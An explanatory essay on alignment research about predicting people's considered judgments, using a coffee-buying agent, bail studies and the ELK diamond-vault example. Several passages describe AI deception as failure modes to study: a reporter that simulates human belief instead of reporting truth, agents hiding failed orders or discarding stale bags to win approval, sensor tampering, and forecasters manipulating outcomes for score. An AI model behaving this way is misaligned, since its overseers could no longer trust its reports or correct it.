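Economists have also long replied that we can see what people want only through what they do, a view Kleinberg and colleagues trace to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on revealed preference. If a designer may overrule someone's choices by appealing to a preference that never shows in behaviour, nobody can prove the designer wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues largely concede this. They say that no one can measure true preferences, and that by "preferences" they mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately.

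On that definition, the breakfast answer is behaviour just as much as the 3 a.m. tap, and the dispute is about which behaviour should have authority. The essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* counts a hidden quantity, such as a preference, as well inferred if it predicts well in many different situations. A claim that the owner "really wants to spend less" should therefore help to predict returns, complaints and budgets as well as taps. This test rules out some bad explanations, but not all the rival ones that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

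It also suggests using a small number of careful decisions to correct a large number of quick ones. Suppose the coffee agent has records of 1,000 taps, and the owner reconsiders 20 daytime taps and 20 night ones over breakfast. If the owner stands by 19 of the daytime taps but only 12 of the night ones, the agent should give less weight to every night tap, including those the owner never reviewed. This works as long as the reviewed taps are typical of the rest.

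### An attempt to predict slow judgments

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to build a proper test of this idea. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people judged whether statements such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" were true, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether politicians' claims were true, with access to a search engine.

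Each person gave a probability quickly and could then revise it twice. In the estimation task, people had 15 seconds for the quick answer, then another 60 seconds for the first revision and another 180 for the second. For the political claims, the limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The aim was to predict each person's slow answer, whether or not it was correct.

Slow judgments are expensive to collect, so Evans and colleagues also hid 97% of them from the algorithms during training but left most of the quick ones visible. The table gives the average squared error, where lower is better.

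| Method | Estimation: all slow answers | Estimation: 3% of them | Politics: all slow answers | Politics: 3% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Predict the correct answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Predict people's usual answer to true or false statements | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
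| Matrix method that finds patterns across people and questions | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |

Predicting that people would be certain of the correct answer was worse than always predicting 50%, because people hedge and are sometimes wrong. With only 3% of the slow answers, the regression kept about 60% of its advantage over the 50% guess on the estimation task and about 70% on the political claims, but that advantage was small to begin with, especially for politics. The regression ignored both who was answering and what the question said, so its success suggests that the other methods had learned little about either.

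Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor testing ground, for three reasons:

- Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones, but the two were too similar. People could also stop early, so some "slow" answers took half a minute.
- Half the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task, which made it hard to tell real differences between people from noise.
- Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms of the time to learn from the wording.

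They recommended tasks that reward longer research, many more answers per person, and richer responses than a single probability. They also started a third task, in which researchers judged how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Today's language models could probably solve the wording problem, since they can read a politician's claim and research it, but the first two problems require better data from people.

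A direct repeat of the experiment doesn't seem to exist. The closest later work is theoretical. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, write a person's mistake in situation X as

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

where D is the actual decision and D* is the considered one. Someone who trusts every choice assumes that ε is zero. A company that enrols all its staff in a pension by default assumes that everyone errs in the same direction. And an ordinary recommender system assumes that the errors average out, so that predicting D is good enough. With permission prompts they clearly don't average out, because tired people err towards "yes".

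### How much reflection?

A system that aims at the considered decision needs some account of how the person would reach it. D* leaves out anything the person could not have known, and it doesn't change if their tastes change later. But it doesn't specify how long they think or who helps them. Ludwig and colleagues say a machine could do much of the thinking for the person, and they treat how to divide the work as a design choice.

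Time alone may not change much. Four minutes of thought changed people's estimates less than Evans and colleagues had hoped, presumably because people who don't know what a whale weighs can't work it out by thinking longer. For the coffee order, checking the cupboard would probably help more than another hour of thought.

Helping people decide can change their decisions more, but the helper then influences the result. Ludwig and colleagues discuss a retirement-savings scheme in which workers talked to a consultant. The consultant's software usually recommended saving the maximum allowed, and workers who heard this tended to do nothing. So the consultant first asked how much more they were willing to save, and usually capped the advice at an extra 5% of pay. Of the workers, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% agreed to start at their next pay rise and 16% declined. These decisions were much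 more considered than ticking a box on a form, but a different cap might have led to different ones.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest checking whether users have thought enough by presenting the choice again in other ways to a small random sample of them. If the wording no longer changes their answers, they may have reached their considered view. Ludwig and colleagues call the test imperfect, and stubborn people would pass it without having thought about the choice.

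Longer reflection raises a harder problem because it can change the person. Suppose the owner would give up coffee after a year of reading about how farmers grow it. Should the agent stop buying coffee today? *Models of preferences in distant situations*, an essay about people whose circumstances change, points out that the person doesn't have such a preference now and may never have it. The preference can also depend on which experiences lead to it. Someone who becomes poor through medical bills may end up wanting different things from someone who becomes poor through one bad investment. An AI that could choose those experiences could therefore choose the resulting preference.

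Some proposals still accept very long reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" would have an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. Christiano's *Approval directed agents* requires much less, since the agent needs only the rating an overseer would give an action after long consideration.

If "at length" means a few hours, the person's concerns should be much the same afterwards. The agent also doesn't need a final account of the overseer's values, so the overseer can keep thinking for years while the agent follows each change of mind. With unlimited reflection, the prediction has to be right about where the thinking would lead, and a small early error could result in a very different conclusion.

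The obvious objection to a limit of a few hours is that it leaves most blind spots in place. An afternoon's thought would probably not have turned many slave owners against slavery. An agent with that limit would have gone along with them until they or their society changed, which is a drawback of tying an AI to people as they are. Even with a short limit, someone still has to decide whether the overseer thinks alone, rested, or with an adviser.

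Still, people can check a forecast of what they would decide after a few hours' thought by doing the thinking, which is impossible if the forecast assumes a thousand years of thought. This suggests that, in practice, a system shouldn't assume more reflection than someone will actually do in the audits. If the owner is willing to spend ten minutes reviewing a randomly chosen bulk order, the agent can predict what the owner would decide after ten minutes' thought.

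## What if the person and the machine know different things?

If the person knows more than the machine, a prediction of their judgment can still be a good guide, provided the ratings reflect how bad a mistake would be and the machine can ask the person questions. The problem is much harder if the machine knows more, because a predictor of human judgments will predict approval of harm that the person cannot see. Nobody has found a general solution to this.

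### When the person knows more

In an example from *Approval directed agents*, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge. The agent puts the chance of a collapse at 1% and expects its overseer to know for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Crossing is best if the bridge holds and a detour is best if it would collapse, so crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has an expected rating of 0.01. The agent therefore crosses, with a 1% chance of falling into the river.

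The forecast is right that the overseer would probably approve, but these ratings penalize a needless detour as much as a collapse. Suppose instead that a safe crossing scores 0, a detour −1 and a collapse −1,000. Crossing then has an expected score of 0.99 × 0 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −10, so the agent takes the detour. It would cross only if the risk of collapse were below one in a thousand.

Christiano suggests that the overseer could also rate actions by what the agent knew at the time. Crossing a bridge that the agent thought had a 1% chance of collapsing would then get a low rating, even if the overseer knew the bridge was sound. He thinks the overseer should probably use both methods, which is easier if they understand what the agent is thinking and which possibilities it considers.

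The agent could also ask. If asking takes a minute, which lowers the score by 0.1, and the agent then does the right thing, its expected score is about −0.11, better than crossing or detouring without asking. But under the 1-or-0 ratings, asking never gets a 1, because someone who already knows about the bridge will always rate either crossing or turning around as best. Christiano would have overseers sometimes require a real consultation when the stakes are high, even if the agent already knows the answer, so that it will also ask when it only thinks it knows.

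### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

A subtler problem with imitation is that the agent can mistake its own actions for evidence about things only the person knows. Suppose the owner buys two kilos of coffee only when guests are coming, and the agent can't see the guest list. In the owner's records, a two-kilo order is strong evidence of guests, and orders for milk and cake usually follow it. Now suppose the agent shops alone and one week buys two kilos, because the owner sometimes does. It then takes its own order as evidence that guests are coming and buys milk and cake, even though none are.

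Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this fault with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model of the expert's behaviour that lacks this knowledge picks either box with probability ½. Having picked box 1, it then calculates:

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = 1

That would be correct if the expert had chosen. Since the model chose, the right answer is

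P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = ½

where "do" marks an action that the model took itself, which carries no information about what the expert knew.

The problem gets worse over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines, where the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert to be imitated picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They show three 20-round runs in which the imitator treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them. It settled on the best machine in only one of these runs. In another, it played the same bad machine in 19 of the 20 rounds, though it won only five times. In all three runs shown for the corrected version, the imitator ended up mostly playing the best machine.

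Losing didn't help because the faulty imitator gives more weight to its own choices than to its losses. The expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best one (60% against 10%), so the imitator counts each of its own choices as 6-to-1 evidence in that machine's favour. A loss is only 3-to-1 evidence against the machine (75% against 25%). Together they come to 2 to 1 in favour, so each time the imitator plays a machine and loses, it grows more confident that the machine is the best one.

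One can solve this by asking the expert what they would do in situations that the imitator's own actions have produced. Audits can supply these answers, as long as some take place after the agent has been acting alone for a while. Collecting more records of the expert's behavior won't solve it, because the expert's hidden knowledge would shape even a dataset with every possible sequence of events. The problem is smaller when the agent can observe most of what the expert could. For example, an agent that can read the owner's calendar has little reason to infer from its own shopping that guests are coming.

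A follow-up paper listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a related problem: when a model generates a series of actions, its implicit assumption about what kind of agent is acting can lead to poor choices. For example, a model trained on the games of average chess players might avoid a sound sacrifice because it predicts that an average player would botch the follow-up, even though the model itself could be making those moves.

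### Outcomes that nobody recorded

An agent that disagrees with its owner could check past records to see which of them is usually right. But those records include outcomes only for the cases people approved. If the owner bought the coffee, the agent can find out how much went stale, but a refused purchase has no outcome to check. Those refusals include every case in which a formula would have bought and the owner didn't.

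D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the selective labels problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made very small loans. D'Amour could check whether borrowers had repaid when a model would have refused loans that the loan officers approved, but not when it would have approved loans that the officers refused, because those loans were never made.

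The best-known study of the problem, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, concerns bail. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make that prediction from court records. They couldn't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, because the judges had also seen the defendants in court and may have noticed something that wasn't in the records.

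They got around this by using differences between judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. The team started with the people whom lenient judges had released, since their outcomes were known, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it was jailing as many people as a stricter judge would. The algorithm's choices would have prevented more crime than the stricter judges' choices did. In a simulation of a full policy, which needed further assumptions, either crime fell by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

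Kleinberg and colleagues also fitted a model to the judges' decisions, and it too did better than the judges. So whatever the judges were reacting to in the courtroom seems to have added more noise than useful information to their decisions (in the lens model's terms, C was low).

A later randomised trial was much less favourable to the machine. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of cases. The algorithm used a risk score based on age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without payment. The table shows the 943 cases in which the judge decided without seeing the recommendation.

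| | Score recommends release | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases without payment | 54.1% | 20.7% |
| Judge demands cash bail | 9.4% | 15.8% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone were worse than the judge's, mainly because they would have required cash from more people who would have caused no trouble. Decisions made by a large language model alone were also worse than the judge's.

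The score's decisions can be graded even though some outcomes are missing. The only missing outcomes that matter are those in the bottom-left cell, where the judge demanded bail and the score would not have. In the top-right cell, the judge released people for whom the score recommended bail, so their outcomes are known. Suppose 80% of those people behaved well (an invented figure). The score was then wrong about people who make up 16.6% of all cases and right about another 4.1%, which puts its error rate 12.4 percentage points above the judge's before the bottom-left cell is counted. That gap shrinks to 3 points if the score was right about everyone in the bottom-left cell, which holds 9.4% of cases, and grows to nearly 22 points if it was wrong about all of them. The range is wide, but the judge makes fewer errors throughout it. Ben-Michael and colleagues get narrower ranges by combining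 the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation with those in which the judge did not.

The two studies can both be right. The New York algorithm learned from a very large set of records, whereas the Wisconsin score applies a fixed formula to a short list of facts, and the courts also differ. A person's extra knowledge may help a lot in one setting and not at all in another, so developers need to test its value where they plan to use the predictor. This is easy with coffee. With the owner's permission, the agent could occasionally buy a small bag the owner would have refused and see whether anyone drinks it. Testing is harder in court, because a court can't release people at random to fill the gaps in its data.

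### When the machine knows more

The agent can see from the roaster's stock data that the coffee goes stale in four months. The owner can't see this, so a year's supply at 60% off looks like a good deal. A predictor of the owner's considered decision forecasts "yes", and a better predictor forecasts it with more confidence. Audits won't expose the problem either, because the owner, still unaware of the stock data, really does say yes.

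People eventually notice that coffee is stale, but they might never notice some other harms, and those harms worry people who work on more capable AI. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical system in which a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner searches for actions that lead to a future that looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening.

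In the main example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict the camera's picture correctly, a model may have to represent the thief, the screen and the empty stand. The model would then contain that information, but its output would still be a picture of a diamond. **Eliciting latent knowledge**, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report information it contains but doesn't show in its output.

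One approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would write the correct answers for cases they understand, and training would adjust the reporter to match. But two very different reporters would match those answers: a *direct translator*, which reports what the model's internal state implies about the diamond, and a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

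| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | Gone | Still there | Still there |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last case, where the person's label is wrong. Training on such cases would penalise the honest reporter. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why including only correct labels isn't enough: the two reporters then score equally, so training doesn't favour the honest one. Demski's rule about "whatever people labelled as building a bridge" has the same advantage over the intended rule.

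The training data doesn't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, so many proposals try to penalize the human simulator in some other way. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one that relies on how much a reporter's answers vary. A human simulator's answers depend only on what the person can see, so they are the same whether the diamond is safe or has been stolen behind a screen, whereas a direct translator's answers would differ between the two cases. Rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state might therefore favor the translator.

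The counterexample is a reporter that uses the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video. It then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary widely but still contain none of the model's knowledge. The randomisation takes little extra computation, so if the human simulator was simpler and faster than the direct translator, the randomised version is too.

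This standard is demanding, since a proposal fails if anyone can describe a plausible case that breaks it. A real reporter might well turn out to be honest, but the people relying on it couldn't tell from its training score, and the two kinds of reporter would differ in exactly the cases that matter.

### Feedback from people who see only part of it

The ELK argument is informal, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) proves related results about reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method normally assumes that the person giving feedback sees everything the system did. In the paper's model, the person sees only some of it, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the system by how well they think it did.

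The gap between that impression and reality has two parts:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Suppose the owner is comparing three shopping agents over a month, with made-up scores.

| Agent | True value | Overestimate | Underestimate | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops well and reports little | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Shops worse and hides failed orders | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
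| Shops well but pays for a photo of every bag | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The best agent loses to both of the others. Lang and colleagues call the second agent's behaviour deceptive inflation because it makes the owner overestimate the agent. The third agent shows overjustification, meaning that it sacrifices some actual performance to correct the owner's underestimate of it.

They proved that if training on such feedback produces a system that is worse than the best one available, the system must be doing one or both of these things. This is because training picks the system with the highest apparent value, so its apparent value is at least as high as the best system's. If its true value is lower, it must have a larger overestimate than the best system, a smaller underestimate, or both. The result holds even if the person draws sensible conclusions from what they see and the system has no intention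 to deceive.

Lang and colleagues also studied whether a developer could correct for what people couldn't see, if the developer knew exactly what the person saw and what they would have concluded from it. The feedback is then sometimes enough to work out which outcomes the person prefers, but not always. Suppose the owner sees only sealed bags and thinks each is equally likely to be fresh or stale. Someone who values fresh coffee at +4 and stale coffee at −2 will give a sealed bag an average value of +1. So will someone who values them at +2 and 0. Ratings of sealed bags can't distinguish these two people, however many the developer collects, even though only the first thinks stale coffee is worse than none. Developers also rarely have an exact model of what someone believes.

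### Predicting the informed decision

If the problem is that the person lacks information, the natural target for prediction is what they would decide if they had it. This works well in the coffee example because the missing fact fits in a sentence. During audits, the agent can tell the owner, "These beans go stale in four months," record what the owner decides, and learn to predict decisions made with that kind of information.

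Christiano's agent already has this target, since it predicts how an overseer who understood the situation would rate each action. But this assumes that the agent will use its own knowledge, such as the fact that the vault is empty in the stolen diamond example, to work out what an informed person would say. A system trained on audits might instead learn to predict what people say after reading a briefing that satisfies them. This is the ELK problem again, because the two predictions agree whenever the briefing is true and complete.

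Asking a predictor to suppose that something is true raises another difficulty. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out that a model trained to predict observations can only be given observations to suppose. It can predict what follows if the camera shows a diamond, but it can't directly take as given that the diamond is there. Likewise, a developer can't ask such a model what the owner would do knowing that the coffee goes stale, only what the owner would do after receiving a message that says so, which the owner might take for spam.

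The model will also draw conclusions from any assumption it is given. In one of their examples, the assumption is that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one with information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake. A prediction that the owner would refuse the coffee after a warning could similarly rest on a guess about what kind of shop sends warnings.

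In defence of approval-directed agents, Christiano argues that predicting approval is an ordinary prediction problem, and that even a fairly weak system would learn that people disapprove of actions that take control away from them. A simple misunderstanding of the overseer would mostly make the system useless, and for deeper misunderstandings the overseer can approve of the action "consult the overseer". Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* summarises the underlying intuition that such an agent wouldn't lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to.

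These are good answers when the agent is unsure what people want, or when it predicts their verdict on a full and accurate description of its plan. They don't help much against the human simulator, which predicts confidently and correctly what the overseer will say. An overseer who never hears about the lie won't disapprove of it, so the intuition holds only if the agent is already predicting what the overseer would say if fully informed.

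Hubinger and colleagues agree that using a predictor to plan directly would probably require access to its hidden knowledge, but they think it could be very useful without that access. A developer could ask it to predict what a researcher would write after a year's work on a problem. In the vault example, it might predict the report of an inspector who walks in and looks behind the screen. This could reveal a hidden fact, but only if an inspector could find it and the model is predicting an honest human inspector. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model may instead predict the output of another AI system, possibly without anyone realising.

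For harms that show up later, the agent could predict the verdict the owner will give after opening the last bag. That verdict would reflect the staleness without anyone having to explain it. But the agent would have a reason to cheat, like the agent that aims for approval at breakfast. For example, it could throw out the stale bags before the owner gets to them.

### Showing the evidence and helping with the reasoning

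A developer can try to inform the real person instead of predicting what an informed person would decide. For example, the coffee agent can attach the roaster's stock data to its proposal. *Approval directed agents* suggests that the overseer might get enough time and resources to follow the agent's thinking, or that several copies of the overseer might each follow part of it and share what they find. The agent's design could also allow only changes to its thinking that the overseer can still understand.

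Showing the overseer the system's evidence helps only if the evidence is sound and somebody has picked out the relevant parts. A capable system might have millions of relevant records, and if it chooses which ten to show, the overseer still has only a partial view. The overseer also has to be able to interpret the evidence. Most people could read the full data on a new chemical compound and be no better at deciding whether it is safe.

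The Wisconsin trial, in which the judge became no more accurate, is weak evidence against informing people. The judge received a score and a recommendation, which probably summarised records that were available anyway, whereas a warning about stale beans gives the owner new information.

The usual reply to the problem of interpretation is to give the overseer AI assistants, which could search the evidence, explain the chemistry and point out what a proposal omits. But if the assistants know things the overseer doesn't, their explanations raise the same question as the reporter's answers. An assistant that has learned to give explanations people find convincing would do as well in training as one that gives true ones.

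Christiano's answer is to strengthen the overseer and the agent together in small steps, starting with assistants weak enough for people to check. At each step, the overseer must still learn everything important that the new system knows, and if one generation of assistants learns to be merely convincing, it will help train the next. The plan therefore depends on how large a gap in knowledge people can handle at a single step. Researchers can begin to measure this by giving overseers less information than the researchers have.

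## Do predictions change what people and predictors do?

Yes, both can change. Some people decide differently when they believe a machine has already predicted their choice, and people who know their answers train a predictor have reasons to exaggerate. A predictor rewarded for accuracy can sometimes score higher by influencing a decision than by forecasting it honestly. The evidence about people's choices comes from experiments, but most of the evidence about exaggeration and predictors is mathematical.

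### Choosing under a prediction

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies based on Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle, with 1,305 participants. In the main task, Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants chose without knowing the prediction, and the researchers told them that the contents could no longer change.

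| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whether Box B is full or empty. In the first study, 41% of participants still took only Box B with the AI, compared with 26% when a random wheel had supposedly decided the contents. In a larger second study, 42–45% did so with the AI and 15% with a random generator. Across both studies, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39. About 43% of the people facing the AI gave it up. Compared with everyone taking both boxes, this cut the group's earnings by 10.7% if Box B was full, when the two boxes together paid four dollars, and by 42.9% if it was empty.

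Participants believed that an AI had predicted their choice, though none had, and some seem to have treated their own choice as evidence of what it had predicted. Even by that reasoning, the AI would have to be right more than two thirds of the time for taking only Box B to pay more on average. Participants put its accuracy at about 62%, and those who took only Box B were not significantly more confident in it than those who took both boxes.

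Predictions by human experts also have this effect. In a third study, people made hypothetical choices in situations such as a job search in which one company had already made its decision, based on a prediction of whether the candidate would interview elsewhere. They made the choice equivalent to giving up the dollar 11% of the time when there was no prediction, 27% when an AI made the prediction and 37% when a human expert did.

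In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each. The AI always predicted "only B" for half of them and "both" for the other half. Although the predictions never changed, their accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came from the second group, which found Box B empty every time. By the last round, 69% of that group were taking both boxes, as predicted.

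Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A **self-fulfilling prediction** is one that comes true because someone made it or acted on it. A plainer explanation is that people who keep finding a box empty learn to take the dollar, whatever they think of the AI. On either explanation, the predictor was right more often even though it had not become better at predicting.

This can distort any accuracy figure that a developer collects after release. Suppose the coffee agent's forecasts match the owner's decisions 70% of the time when the owner hasn't seen them. The agent then starts showing its forecast beside each offer, and the owner goes along with a third of the forecasts they would otherwise have contradicted. Measured accuracy rises to 80%, even though the forecasts haven't changed. If the developer then retrains the predictor on those decisions, it learns a mixture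 of the owner's judgment and its own influence.

A forecast can have this effect even if the agent never shows it to the owner. If the agent predicts that the owner won't want tea and stops ordering any, the owner will drink coffee because there is nothing else in the cupboard, and the records will appear to confirm the forecast. Audits measure accuracy more reliably, provided the owner decides before seeing the forecast or anything the agent did because of it.

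### Exaggerating to teach the machine

People can also influence the predictor on purpose. Suppose three flatmates share a coffee agent and rate how strong they want their coffee from 0 to 10, and the agent buys coffee of the average strength. They want 3, 5 and 8, so honest answers would average 5.3. The third flatmate says 10 instead of 8, which raises the average to 6. The first notices and says 0 instead of 3, which lowers it to 5.

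The coffee is now about as strong as it would have been if everyone had been honest, but the agent's records are wrong about two of the three people. If the flatmate who wants 8 moves out and takes the agent along, the agent will buy the strongest coffee in the shop. Using the median would have avoided this, because the median of 3, 5 and 8 is 5, and neither flatmate can move it closer to their own taste by exaggerating. However, the median ignores how strongly anyone feels.

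Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the same problem for reward models trained on several people's comparisons. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. None of the existing methods they examined is strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by greatly overstating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

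Making a method fully strategyproof can also greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. A classic voting theorem shows that if voters can never gain by lying, the rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to prove that, with k raters, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case.

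Their partial remedy is to estimate each rater's preferences separately, take the median weight on each feature, and score options cautiously when there is little data. Raters then gain less from lying as each answers more questions, and with enough raters and answers the result approaches the best one. They avoid the voting theorem by assuming that the system can adjust every feature independently, as if it could always find coffee of any strength at any price.

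These theorems describe what raters could gain by exaggerating, but experiments that measure how often real raters exaggerate seem to be scarce. A paid contractor who will never use the product has little reason to exaggerate. The owner of an agent has more reason, even without flatmates to outvote. Someone might refuse a good offer of coffee because they expect accepting it to bring 20 more offers like it. That refusal is sensible, but a predictor would record it as a judgment about the coffee.

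### When the best-scoring forecast isn't honest

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. It is **proper** if a forecaster can't expect a higher score than they get by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a lower expected score. Log-likelihood is one such rule, and developers train large language models on a version of it. Another is the quadratic score:

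score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities)

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that the owner will say yes. Reporting 70% has an expected score of 0.58, while reporting either 50% or 90% has an expected score of 0.50. With two possible outcomes, reporting a probability that differs from the forecaster's belief by d lowers the expected score by 2d², so forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe.

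That guarantee assumes that the forecast has no influence on the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules relies on this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined what happens without it. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If the AI gives a probability p, the actual chance of a run becomes:

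f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts are honest, meaning that the chance of a run matches the forecast once readers have seen it. The table gives the expected quadratic scores for these three and for a forecast that a run is certain.

| Forecast chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
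| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The 60% forecast is as honest as the other two but scores much worse, because an uncertain event is harder to predict. A forecaster that maximises its score therefore has a reason to make the outcome more certain, but the scoring rule gives it no reason to prefer a safe bank to a ruined one. The highest-scoring forecast is 100%, which overstates the danger and nearly guarantees a run.

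Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is typical. For every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast isn't the best-scoring one, and under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast short of complete certainty is almost never honest. The possible error shrinks as the forecast's influence shrinks. With two outcomes, one can design a rule that keeps the forecaster as close to honesty as one likes, but the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. A human expert might have to be offered millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near a half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee this closeness to honesty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and builds a simple class of rules that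 avoids it in a model with two outcomes.

Forecasts that influence what they predict are called performative. In 2020, Perdomo and other researchers introduced a mathematical framework for them, which distinguishes two properties that coincide in ordinary forecasting. A forecast is *performatively stable* if, given the outcomes it produces, no other forecast would fit them better. It is *performatively optimal* if it scores highest when each forecast is judged by the outcomes it would produce. In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% are stable, while 100% is optimal.

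The training method affects whether a developer gets an optimal or a stable forecast. Rewarding a system for its final score pushes it towards the optimal forecast, including any manipulation that improves the score. A developer can instead collect the outcomes, adjust the forecasts to fit as if they had no effect on the outcomes, and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this process leads to a stable forecast, and that the starting point determines which one. The result may still be a bank run, but the system hasn't selected it for being easy to predict.

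A stable, calibrated forecast can still be useless. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a developer can always find a calibrated predictor efficiently, no matter how its forecasts influence outcomes, but that this predictor may explain none of the variation in what people do. For example, if an agent shows every owner a 50% forecast for every offer, and this leaves them so undecided that half say yes, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help predict which offers owners will accept.

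### Options that nobody takes

Forecasts can also influence which option someone chooses, and then nobody finds out what would have happened with the others. This makes it hard to check a predictor on loans that were refused. It also lets a forecaster profit from lying, as an example in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows.

A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher chance of profit in the final forecast. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert it consults agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. The company pays experts for improving the forecast, as measured by the quadratic score, but it can only check the forecast for the option it chooses.

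If the expert is honest, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company invests in solar. The expert then has an expected reward of 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast by one third, and the company ends up with the worse investment.

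Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, proved that strict incentives for honesty in such a market require every option to have some chance of being chosen. One way to provide them is to divide each score by the probability of choosing that option. Suppose the company takes the option that looks best 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. An honest expert now expects

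0.05 × (2/9 ÷ 0.05) = 2/9

from the solar correction, even though the company will probably choose wind. Lying about wind no longer raises that figure, because the larger chance of choosing solar cancels out against the smaller multiplier. The lie also has an expected cost of 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32, so the expert would lose about 0.10 overall.

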